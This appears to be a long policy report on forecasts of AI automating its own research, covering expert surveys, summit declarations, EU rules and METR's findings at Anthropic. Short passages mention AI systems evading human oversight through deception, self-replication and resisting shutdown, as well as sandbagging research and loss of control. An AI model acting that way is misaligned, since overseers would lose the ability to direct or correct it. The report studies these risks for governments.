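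Other experts expect computing power, slow experiments or real-world friction to hold progress back. They include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who discussed reasons not to expect explosive growth in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil and Besiroglu were launching a company to automate all work at the time, so people can doubt an intelligence explosion without having a low opinion of AI. The best argument for this view is that AI has first taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check. If the remaining tasks are of a different kind, automating the easy ones quickly only means that companies reach the hard ones sooner.

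A third group thinks current evidence is not enough to settle the matter. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and found good empirical support for the claim that companies are automating AI research, but much less for any estimate of how far this speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a steeper trend starting with its latest models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up.

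AI's effect on researchers' productivity is also hard to measure. METR (2026) points out that most benchmarks of AI research lack a good human baseline, and that AI agents may solve textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that frontier companies use. Two sets of self-reported estimates put the gain at about twofold and fourfold, but both came with strong warnings.

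METR's investigation at Anthropic, published in November, found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled, so the case for suspending judgement about *present* acceleration is weaker than it was in August. There is still a strong case for suspending judgement about whether progress is compounding, because it can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that people had developed.

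Many experts also hold parts of more than one view. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, held in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 expressed scepticism about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Eleven of the 25 named computing power as a possible limit, but some of them saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more.

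The researchers interviewed at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. These counts are rough because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and an AI model categorized many of their answers. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), the lead interviewer writes that interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the process would be "recursive", with the improvements building on one another.

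### The Epoch AI interviews of 2024

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight AI researchers from industry, universities and non-profits. All had published at leading conferences or had similar experience. They described their work, predicted how much of it AI would automate within five years, and commented on tests meant to measure AI's research ability.

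All eight researchers expected engineering to be the main driver of automation. Coming up with a hypothesis was crucial but fairly quick, whereas writing and debugging the code to test it took much of even senior researchers' time. They differed on how soon AI could do this engineering. Two expected AI agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only a modest effect, and one of them called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four thought AI would become more helpful but fully automate few tasks.

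The researchers also said AI would have to improve in open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning, novelty and reliability. If an unreliable agent tries a new design and reports that it failed, a researcher has to find out whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake.

Owen showed the eight researchers example tests, such as replacing one component of a model with a more efficient version and measuring the result. Six thought an AI system that could pass such tests would automate a substantial share of researchers' hours, but six also doubted that AI would be able to do so in the near future. On the component test, one researcher thought such a system would do work that fills 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If AI did its share instantly, the first researcher would work 2.5 times as fast. The second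 would work about 5% faster if the system saved three days in a 60-day project. Two ministries could therefore draw very different conclusions about takeoff from the same test result, depending on which researcher they had asked.

The most optimistic predictions look the most accurate so far. AISI's primer of November 2026 describes AI agents that write code and run experiments, and the five-year period does not end until 2029. The upper bound of 20–50% already looks too low if the self-reported gains that METR cites are even roughly right. But eight people are too few to show what the field believed in 2024, and most of them stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions. The interviews were also about automation, so someone who correctly predicted that AI would write the code may still be wrong about whether progress will compound.

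### The CSET workshop of 2025

CSET's closed-door workshop lasted a day and a half and included participants from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. CSET lists 14 authors on the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, and thanks six other participants who could not help write it. The authors include Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, while Kapoor, probably the best-known sceptic at the workshop, is one of the six. This may have affected the report's emphasis, although it describes the sceptical position carefully and two of its diagrams are adapted from Kapoor's.

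Participants agreed that frontier companies already use their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them, and most expected this to increase. One company employee described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. Participants also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start preparing for one, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is.

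CSET found that people often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation works:

| Model | What happens as AI takes over research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Faster progress overcomes each remaining obstacle | Productivity rises 10-fold, 100-fold, then 1,000-fold |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but the work yields too little to sustain further gains | Abilities level off fairly early |
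| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation | Those tasks limit the overall pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

These models make it hard for new evidence to change anyone's mind. In 2025, for example, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that companies would soon fix. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that AI is approaching full automation or only that it is running out of easy tasks.

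Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies. Some thought an AI system good enough to automate AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data for each field, or would have to learn by trial and error, as human experts do in much of science. If the second group is right, a takeoff inside AI companies would take time to affect other fields, and governments could use that time to respond.

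The workshop proposed three groups of indicators. The first covers broad abilities that AI would need for research, such as completing long tasks, handling messy ones and learning new skills on the job. The second is a set of benchmarks for AI research, ordered from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and finally directing a research programme. The third comes from inside companies and includes spending, hiring, the size of the tasks that staff give to AI, and the gap between internal and public models. CSET rated three indicators as especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and researchers' own impressions.

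The ladder has a serious weakness as a warning system because CSET knew of no benchmarks for its top two rungs, and results there might not show much progress until shortly before full automation. Tracking how fast AI climbs the lower rungs would help a little. Company records are more realistic, but they tend to lag behind events, and companies can choose which ones to publish. One proposed sign that favors the expanding pie model over the explosion model is that staff keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do.

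### What common hedges mean

Official texts use several kinds of hedge when they discuss the pace of AI, and each gives the reader different information.

"Experts disagree" means only that credible people hold more than one view. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase about whether automated research could "dramatically accelerate" AI progress, then give forecasts of 20% and 8% for a threefold speed-up. These come from METR (2025), a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting, who gave the higher figure, and ten superforecasters, who gave the lower. Both groups thought the speed-up plausible but unlikely, so they disagreed mainly about how unlikely it was. When they assumed that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, close to the specialists' 20.5%, which had hardly changed.

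The superforecasters and the specialists disagreed far more about the consequences of rapid progress than about acceleration itself. METR asked about four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each event, and the specialists' was above 18%. A reader told only that experts disagree about acceleration would not learn this.

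A second kind of hedge is to list scenarios without ranking them. Bengio and colleagues describe the OECD's four scenarios as "all plausible by 2030". This implies that the authors saw no good reason to exclude any of them, but not that each has a 25% chance. Listing views side by side can also hide how unevenly experts are split. For example, an official could accurately summarise Field's interviews as "some researchers think AI could recursively improve itself, while others dismiss the idea", but this would give the two sides about equal space even though only two of the 25 interviewees clearly belonged to the second group.

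Passages about time horizons often use conditionals. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". The sentence gives no probability that the trend will continue, so people who put the chance at 30% and at 90% could both have written it. It also leaves out what would happen if the trend sped up, which is the most important case for takeoff.

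The phrase "cannot be ruled out" describes the limits of the evidence. When the Chinese standards committee TC260 used such wording for a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, it could have meant a 1% chance or a 60% chance. The phrase is much more useful with a central estimate. Bengio and colleagues write that algorithms for language models seem to become three times as efficient each year, but that studies cannot rule out a gain anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, the central estimate gives an 81-fold gain and the range runs from 16-fold to about 1,300-fold, which is very wide but still usable for planning.

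Verbal probabilities are most informative when the author uses a fixed scale. When the NCSC calls fully automated advanced cyberattacks before 2027 "unlikely", for example, it means a probability of 25–35%. Without a scale, one reader may take the word to mean 5% and another 40%.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows that an official body can report disagreement more fully. On economic growth, it gives a conservative estimate, in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and intermediate ones, in which GDP ends up 5–7% higher. It also describes one full-automation scenario in which output grows roughly tenfold, and cites a median from a large survey. Readers can see the range of estimates and roughly where the middle is. But the panel gives no such breakdown for automated AI research, and it does not publish how many of its members doubted any particular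 statement.

### The comparison with climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed scale in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Its authors also rate their confidence in a finding, based on the amount of evidence and how well the evidence and experts agree. They generally give a probability only when their confidence is fairly high.

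The IPCC's 2021 report projected a likely sea level rise of about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 with very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough. AI assessments hedge in the same way, but the IPCC also gives a likely range to compare with the extreme and identifies the gap in knowledge that prevents it from ruling the extreme out.

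AI panels could not simply copy the probabilities used in climate science, because climate scientists can test their models against physical theory, more than a century of measurements and evidence from past climates, while nobody has observed an AI takeoff. But the separate ratings for evidence and agreement would work well for AI. Based on the record so far, a panel might report fairly strong evidence and high agreement that AI helps with the engineering in AI research, but limited evidence and low agreement that this help will compound. Phrases such as "experts disagree" and "highly uncertain" tend to obscure the difference between these two claims.

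The IPCC also declines to say how likely its emissions scenarios are, since they depend on what governments and companies choose to do. AI scenarios partly depend on such choices too, so a panel could reasonably decline to estimate the chance that investors keep paying for larger training runs, and still estimate what would probably happen if they did.

### Should AI panels give probabilities?

One reason to ask a panel for numerical forecasts is that readers otherwise supply their own numbers, which vary a lot. Asking also forces the panel to define its terms. For its survey, METR had to define "a threefold acceleration", so it asked whether any two-year period before 2029 would increase effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms, as much as the six years from 2018 to 2024 did. Forecasts like this can be scored later, which is hard to do with a list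 of plausible futures.

Conditional forecasts can also show which evidence would change forecasters' estimates. In the METR survey, when asked to assume that AI had succeeded at month-long research projects, the superforecasters gave an estimate close to the specialists', while the specialists barely changed theirs. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on a benchmark of day-long tasks, because many of them already expected this by 2027. A testing institute could use these results to decide which tests to build.

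One serious objection is that numbers can seem more reliable than they are. The 20% forecast has appeared in an international report backed by more than 30 countries and organisations, but it is the median answer of eight people. METR warns that some participants seem to have understood the questions differently, and that their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. In a group this small, replacing one or two people could noticeably change the median. A government might also take 8% as a reason to ignore the subject, although few would ignore an 8% chance of a war.

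A single figure can also hide disagreement. Suppose 36 of a panel's 40 members put the chance of a fast takeoff at 5% and the other four put it at 90%. The average is 13.5%, the same as if all 40 had answered 13.5%. In the first case, a minister should ask what the four know or assume that the others don't. Publishing every answer anonymously would show the split, and collecting the answers before members discuss them would reduce the pressure to conform.

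Panels should probably give probabilities for narrow questions about what will happen by a set date, but only rate the evidence and the level of agreement on whether research would compound without limit. They would also need to ask the right people. Field proposes that the American testing institute, CAISI, regularly interview researchers at the top AI companies under a promise of anonymity. If CAISI also asked sceptics at universities a few of the same questions with set dates, it could check within a year or two which group forecast better.

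## How official vocabulary changed from Bletchley to 2026

Since 2023, four international AI summits have ended with written declarations. These declarations record what governments were willing to say together, so they are poor evidence of what any one government believed. The summits' warnings about AI escaping human control were most specific in May 2024. Later summits focused more on access, jobs and growth, while some technical bodies wrote more openly about automated AI research.

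### The British papers of October 2023

In the week before the first summit, at Bletchley Park, the British government published a discussion paper on frontier AI and two supporting papers. Its announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, listed loss of control as one of the discussion paper's subjects, alongside misuse and harms to society.

The discussion paper, UK government's *Frontier AI*, first explains AI progress without any feedback loop. Spending on training compute was roughly tripling each year, the cost of computing was falling by about 30% a year, and better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result each year. Together these multiply effective compute each year by

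3 × (1 / 0.7) × 2 ≈ 8.6,

which is within the range implied by the figures Amodei had given the Senate that July. The drafters expected rapid progress to continue for several years, since a limit on one input was unlikely to stop the others. After 2030, they thought, developers would probably need new approaches. If a $50 million training run tripled in cost every year for seven years, it would cost about $110 billion (a footnote in the paper says $150 billion).

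The government paper then raised the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. AI already helped researchers create training data, write code and improve the design of models, although AI research was still "mostly non-automated". More automation "may accelerate the pace of AI progress significantly", which would bring very capable systems sooner and leave less time to prepare. This is the central premise of the argument for a fast takeoff, and the paper included it three years before AISI's primer on the subject.

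The evidence for it was thin. The only sources cited for the effect of future automation were a 2023 essay by Tom Davidson and part of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), both of which offer arguments rather than measurements. The feedback loop appears again in a passage on competition, which notes that a leading company might extend its lead by using its own AI to speed up its research. A footnote there quotes Anthropic's prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

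The UK government paper gives no probability that automated research would accelerate progress. It cites surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a greater than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. It also says that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match people generally within twenty years. These statements can both be true, since someone who sees a 15% chance by 2035 may well expect human-level AI much later. The paper says that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others considered it a real possibility. The reviewers included Bengio and Narayanan, who disagree about much of this, which may be one reason the paper is so heavily hedged.

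#### The annex on future risks

GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It judged it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years if developers kept their access to data, computing power, money and skills. It defined AGI as AI that performs at human level or better on most cognitive tasks. The experts' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some expected it never to arrive. GO-Science warned that many of the people predicting an early arrival had a commercial interest in doing so. It also doubted that the concept was useful, because a system could be dangerous without being general.

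GO-Science listed some ability to self-improve after deployment among the things AI would need to meet most definitions of AGI. If so, AI would already have some capacity to improve itself by the time it reached human level. But that capacity could be slight, and the annex does not estimate how much it would speed up progress. The annex gives a modest example of a first step, AI that produces training data or gives feedback to a model in training.

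Self-improvement is also one of five capabilities that, according to the annex, could make an existential threat more likely. The others are autonomy, evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, and situational awareness. Experts disagreed about whether such capabilities could emerge without people designing them. GO-Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but reported that many experts thought it highly unlikely. It added that if dangerous capabilities developed quickly or unexpectedly, they could outpace attempts to make them safe.

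### Four summit texts

| Summit | On pace | On control | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Rapid and uncertain rate of change" | "Unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | "Rapid advancements" | AI that could "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Rapid development", a "major paradigm shift" | Nothing specific | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or UK |
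| New Delhi, February 2026 | An "inflection point" | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US, UK and China |

#### Bletchley

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They considered it especially urgent to understand these risks because AI was changing so fast and unpredictably. The declaration uses the word "acceleration" only once, to describe investment, and does not mention AGI or AI that speeds up AI research.

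The British hosts had published that argument a week earlier, so they knew about it. Some delegations may have objected to including it, or the hosts may never have proposed it for a short text.

The discussions at the summit also went further than the declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) describes a session on unpredictable "leaps" in AI abilities as companies scale up their models. The session's chair, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reported that future systems would "very likely" continue to surprise people.

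#### Seoul

The Seoul summit produced a short declaration by leaders, a statement of intent on safety science, and a longer statement by ministers. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. The ministers said much more about human control of AI than the leaders did. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example through deception, or by replicating and adapting without human permission.

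The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which AI's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

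The ministers' examples were weapons and evading oversight. A model that doubled the speed of its developer's research would not cross either threshold.

#### Paris

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, contains no thresholds and does not mention frontier AI, AGI or loss of control. Its signatories called the role of the earlier summits "essential" and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only AI risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. Their priorities were access, openness, jobs, sustainability, competition and international coordination. They also discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time.

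#### New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists as skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and growth with social benefits. Loss of control would fit under trustworthiness, but none of the pillars is about the pace of AI progress. The declaration treats safety largely as a condition for adoption, calling secure and trustworthy AI the foundation for "building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits".

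Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the New Delhi Declaration included no concrete commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment but with few binding promises. The often-cited total of 88 countries was actually 86 countries and two international organisations. More joined later, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91.

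### Why the summit language changed

Britain and the United States refused to sign the text in Paris, but neither is on record as refusing because it said too much about advanced AI. Britain objected partly because it found the text too weak. A spokesperson said it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" or offer enough practical clarity on global governance, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The United States reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity.

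Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He meant the industry's growth, not AI progress accelerating beyond human level. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that Britain's refusal to sign the declaration might have more to do with rhetoric and signals to markets and trade partners than with a major change in policy.

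The list of signatories does not explain the change well either. The United States, Britain and China all accepted the warnings about control in the Bletchley Declaration, and all three endorsed the New Delhi declaration. If one of them had blocked such language throughout, the Bletchley text would have been as mild as the New Delhi one.

The hosts and their agendas probably explain more of the change. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit", and a host usually has considerable influence over the draft. The number of signatories also roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Most of the newcomers have no frontier AI companies and, like most UN members, care more about access to AI.

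An official who read only the summit texts would have learned less about extreme risks in 2025 than in 2024, even though AI had become more capable. This change in wording does not show that governments had stopped worrying about control.

In Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, governments described the speed of AI only as a fact they had to respond to, not as something they might influence. By contrast, GO-Science's 2023 scenarios listed pace among the trade-offs facing policymakers, since faster development would bring benefits sooner but many people wanted to slow it down so that regulators could keep up.

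### Self-improvement in European rules

Negotiated language can influence later law even when it isn't binding. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, repeats Bletchley's phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law. The recital also lists models copying themselves or training other models as possible risks.

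The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts drafted the Code, and Bengio chaired one of its working groups. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models.

That chapter requires companies to assess loss of control, which it defines as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible causes. A separate list of capabilities that companies must consider includes the ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" and, as the next item, "capabilities to automate AI research and development".

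Listing self-improvement and automated research separately is sensible, because a company can automate its research with a model that never changes itself. However, the Code treats both as sources of risk and sets no limit on how fast AI may improve. It addresses pace more directly by asking companies to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. If a company kept moving its estimated date earlier, regulators would have some warning of an acceleration, although the estimates depend on the company's own judgement.

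### Did official language move steadily towards takeoff?

The table below gives early and later uses of the main terms in official texts. Some earlier uses probably exist, so the dates show roughly when a term entered official writing.

| Term | Early use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | UK discussion paper, October 2023; Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul texts, May 2024; absent from the Paris statement, February 2025 |
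| AGI | Annex on future risks, October 2023, with a definition | US Senate roadmap, May 2024; US-China commission, November 2024, as the goal of a race |
| Loss of control | UK discussion paper, October 2023, as a category of risk | Chinese governance framework, September 2024, in a broader sense; EU Code, July 2025, as a risk companies must assess |
| AI R&D automation | UK discussion paper, October 2023, which describes it without using the term | EU Code, July 2025, as a capability; AISI primer, November 2026, as a defined term |
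| Recursive self-improvement | GO-Science scenarios of 2023, as an unlikely "wildcard" | AISI primer, November 2026, as the end point of automation |
| Take-off | GO-Science scenarios, June 2026, as the name of a scenario | No established use beyond that scenario |

Because the table mixes very different kinds of documents, it may make the shift from "frontier AI" to "takeoff" look steadier than it was. A technical primer will nearly always discuss self-improvement more openly than a declaration that dozens of governments have to accept, so comparing the Bletchley Declaration with AISI's primer exaggerates the change.

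Comparing similar documents is a fairer test. GO-Science's scenarios, China's governance framework and AISI's reports all became more explicit about self-improvement, sudden leaps or automated research. The summits became less explicit after Seoul. The UN's second expert group was also less explicit about superintelligence than its first, though the two groups had different members and mandates.

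Official language as a whole therefore did not change steadily, though the language of the technical bodies roughly did. These bodies seem to have changed their wording mostly for technical reasons. The British drafters of 2023 wrote about AI agents that got stuck in loops and failed at most tasks, while AISI's staff later wrote about agents that were already running experiments.

Even in the technical documents, officials' views changed less than the new vocabulary suggests. By the time AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, British officials were more confident than in 2023 that AI was speeding up its own development, but not much more confident about the later steps towards a takeoff.

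The word "superintelligence" can also come into use without any assessment of how close it is. In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which the headline of Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes as a pact to secure "super intelligence supply chains". According to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it covers critical minerals, chip design and energy networks. These affect how quickly companies can add computing power, but a pact to secure them is not an assessment of whether superintelligence is close.

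### New names for the testing institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation that had held innovators back.

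Two governments dropped the word "safety" within four months, and politics explains this better than any new finding about AI. "Security" and "innovation" suited governments that wanted to attract AI investment and avoid arguments about censorship. The evidence, if anything, favored keeping "safety", since reasoning models had just brought a burst of progress.

Britain's AISI continued to work on the dangers most relevant to takeoff after its name changed. It released its self-replication tests that spring and went on to study sandbagging and automated AI research. The American institute's move towards standards and competition may have affected its priorities more, but it also continued to test frontier models. The institutes' names are therefore a poor measure of official concern, which would appear to have fallen in 2025, just as AISI was expanding its published work on self-replication.

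## Do official assessments lag behind or overstate insiders' views?

Official assessments usually rely on evidence that is a few months old by publication, and AI companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves. As a result, recent official documents have tended to understate how much AI research is already done by AI. Insiders don't know whether automated research will cause an intelligence explosion, so official assessments cannot lag behind them in the same way on that question.

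### What the companies report

Anthropic's AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers this share, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, so no official document from the first half of the year could have used it.

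Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast. If the share keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will reach 51% in January 2027. If its odds keep multiplying at the same rate instead (they rose from 1:99 to about 1:3), it will reach 92% that month. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that its AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast is close to the first projection.

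Chan and colleagues write that in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed R&D tasks that would take employees days. This measure of task length is hard to compare with Anthropic's figure, since a company's AI could do many day-long tasks and still leave most of the work to people.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, overall progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to automation, not to more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

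The company had sounded less sure in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than a doubling. A minister who read only that version might have assumed a speed-up of 1.3. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

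METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which included a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey's small sample and its framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

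#### Warnings from insiders

Some insiders have gone much further than their employers' reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic co-wrote Chan et al. (2026), a paper that the research centre GovAI published on 28 September. They warn that a year's worth of advances could occur in weeks, as Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. They also say that such rapid progress is far from certain, and that limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

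Their advice to governments is more definite than their forecast. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is improving, how they allocate R&D spending and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also suggest limiting how fast capabilities grow, and want governments to prepare ways to shut down dangerous experiments. A government could start collecting this information without believing that an explosion is likely.

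In Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources describe a widening gap between the power of AI and people's ability to control it. Many employees of the two companies no longer believe that their strongest internal models can be safely released. This is good evidence that the companies hold models well ahead of their public ones and that more than a few people are worried. It is weaker evidence about typical staff opinion, since people alarmed enough to talk to a reporter are unlikely to be representative. The worry is also mainly about control rather than the speed of progress, and a model could be too dangerous to release even if progress were slowing.

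### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

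The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because the result also depends on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

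*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, other causes would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.2 and AI would have raised it to 1.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. This seems right if "plausibly attributable" means AI is the main cause, but not if AI has to account for the whole doubling.

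Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected them. The public can check the benchmark analysis, which is the weaker part of the case, but has to trust METR about the rest, including its reasons for thinking AI is the main cause. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

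#### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra reasons that a doubling of overall AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work, because progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If each had contributed half of the old growth and compute's contribution stayed the same, algorithms would now have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total. Cotra puts this factor at 2.5 to 3 under reasonable assumptions, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

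Finding better algorithms takes both thinking and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, output rises with the square root of thinking, so tripling output takes nine times as much thinking. This gives a range of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months, keeping up the new pace takes even more thinking. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten, but stresses that substantially more or less is plausible.

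Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because people find it hard to estimate their own productivity. Even if the 26% of work led by AI took no human time, staff would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast to reach a tenfold speed-up overall. That is possible only if AI also does most of the labour in work that people still direct closely.

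#### Other explanations for the jump

Anthropic may have caught up with a change that OpenAI made earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a forum thread that now also covers METR's findings, points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in the same way until late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup. If large-scale training in reasoning caused it, the same training could have caused Anthropic's a year later.

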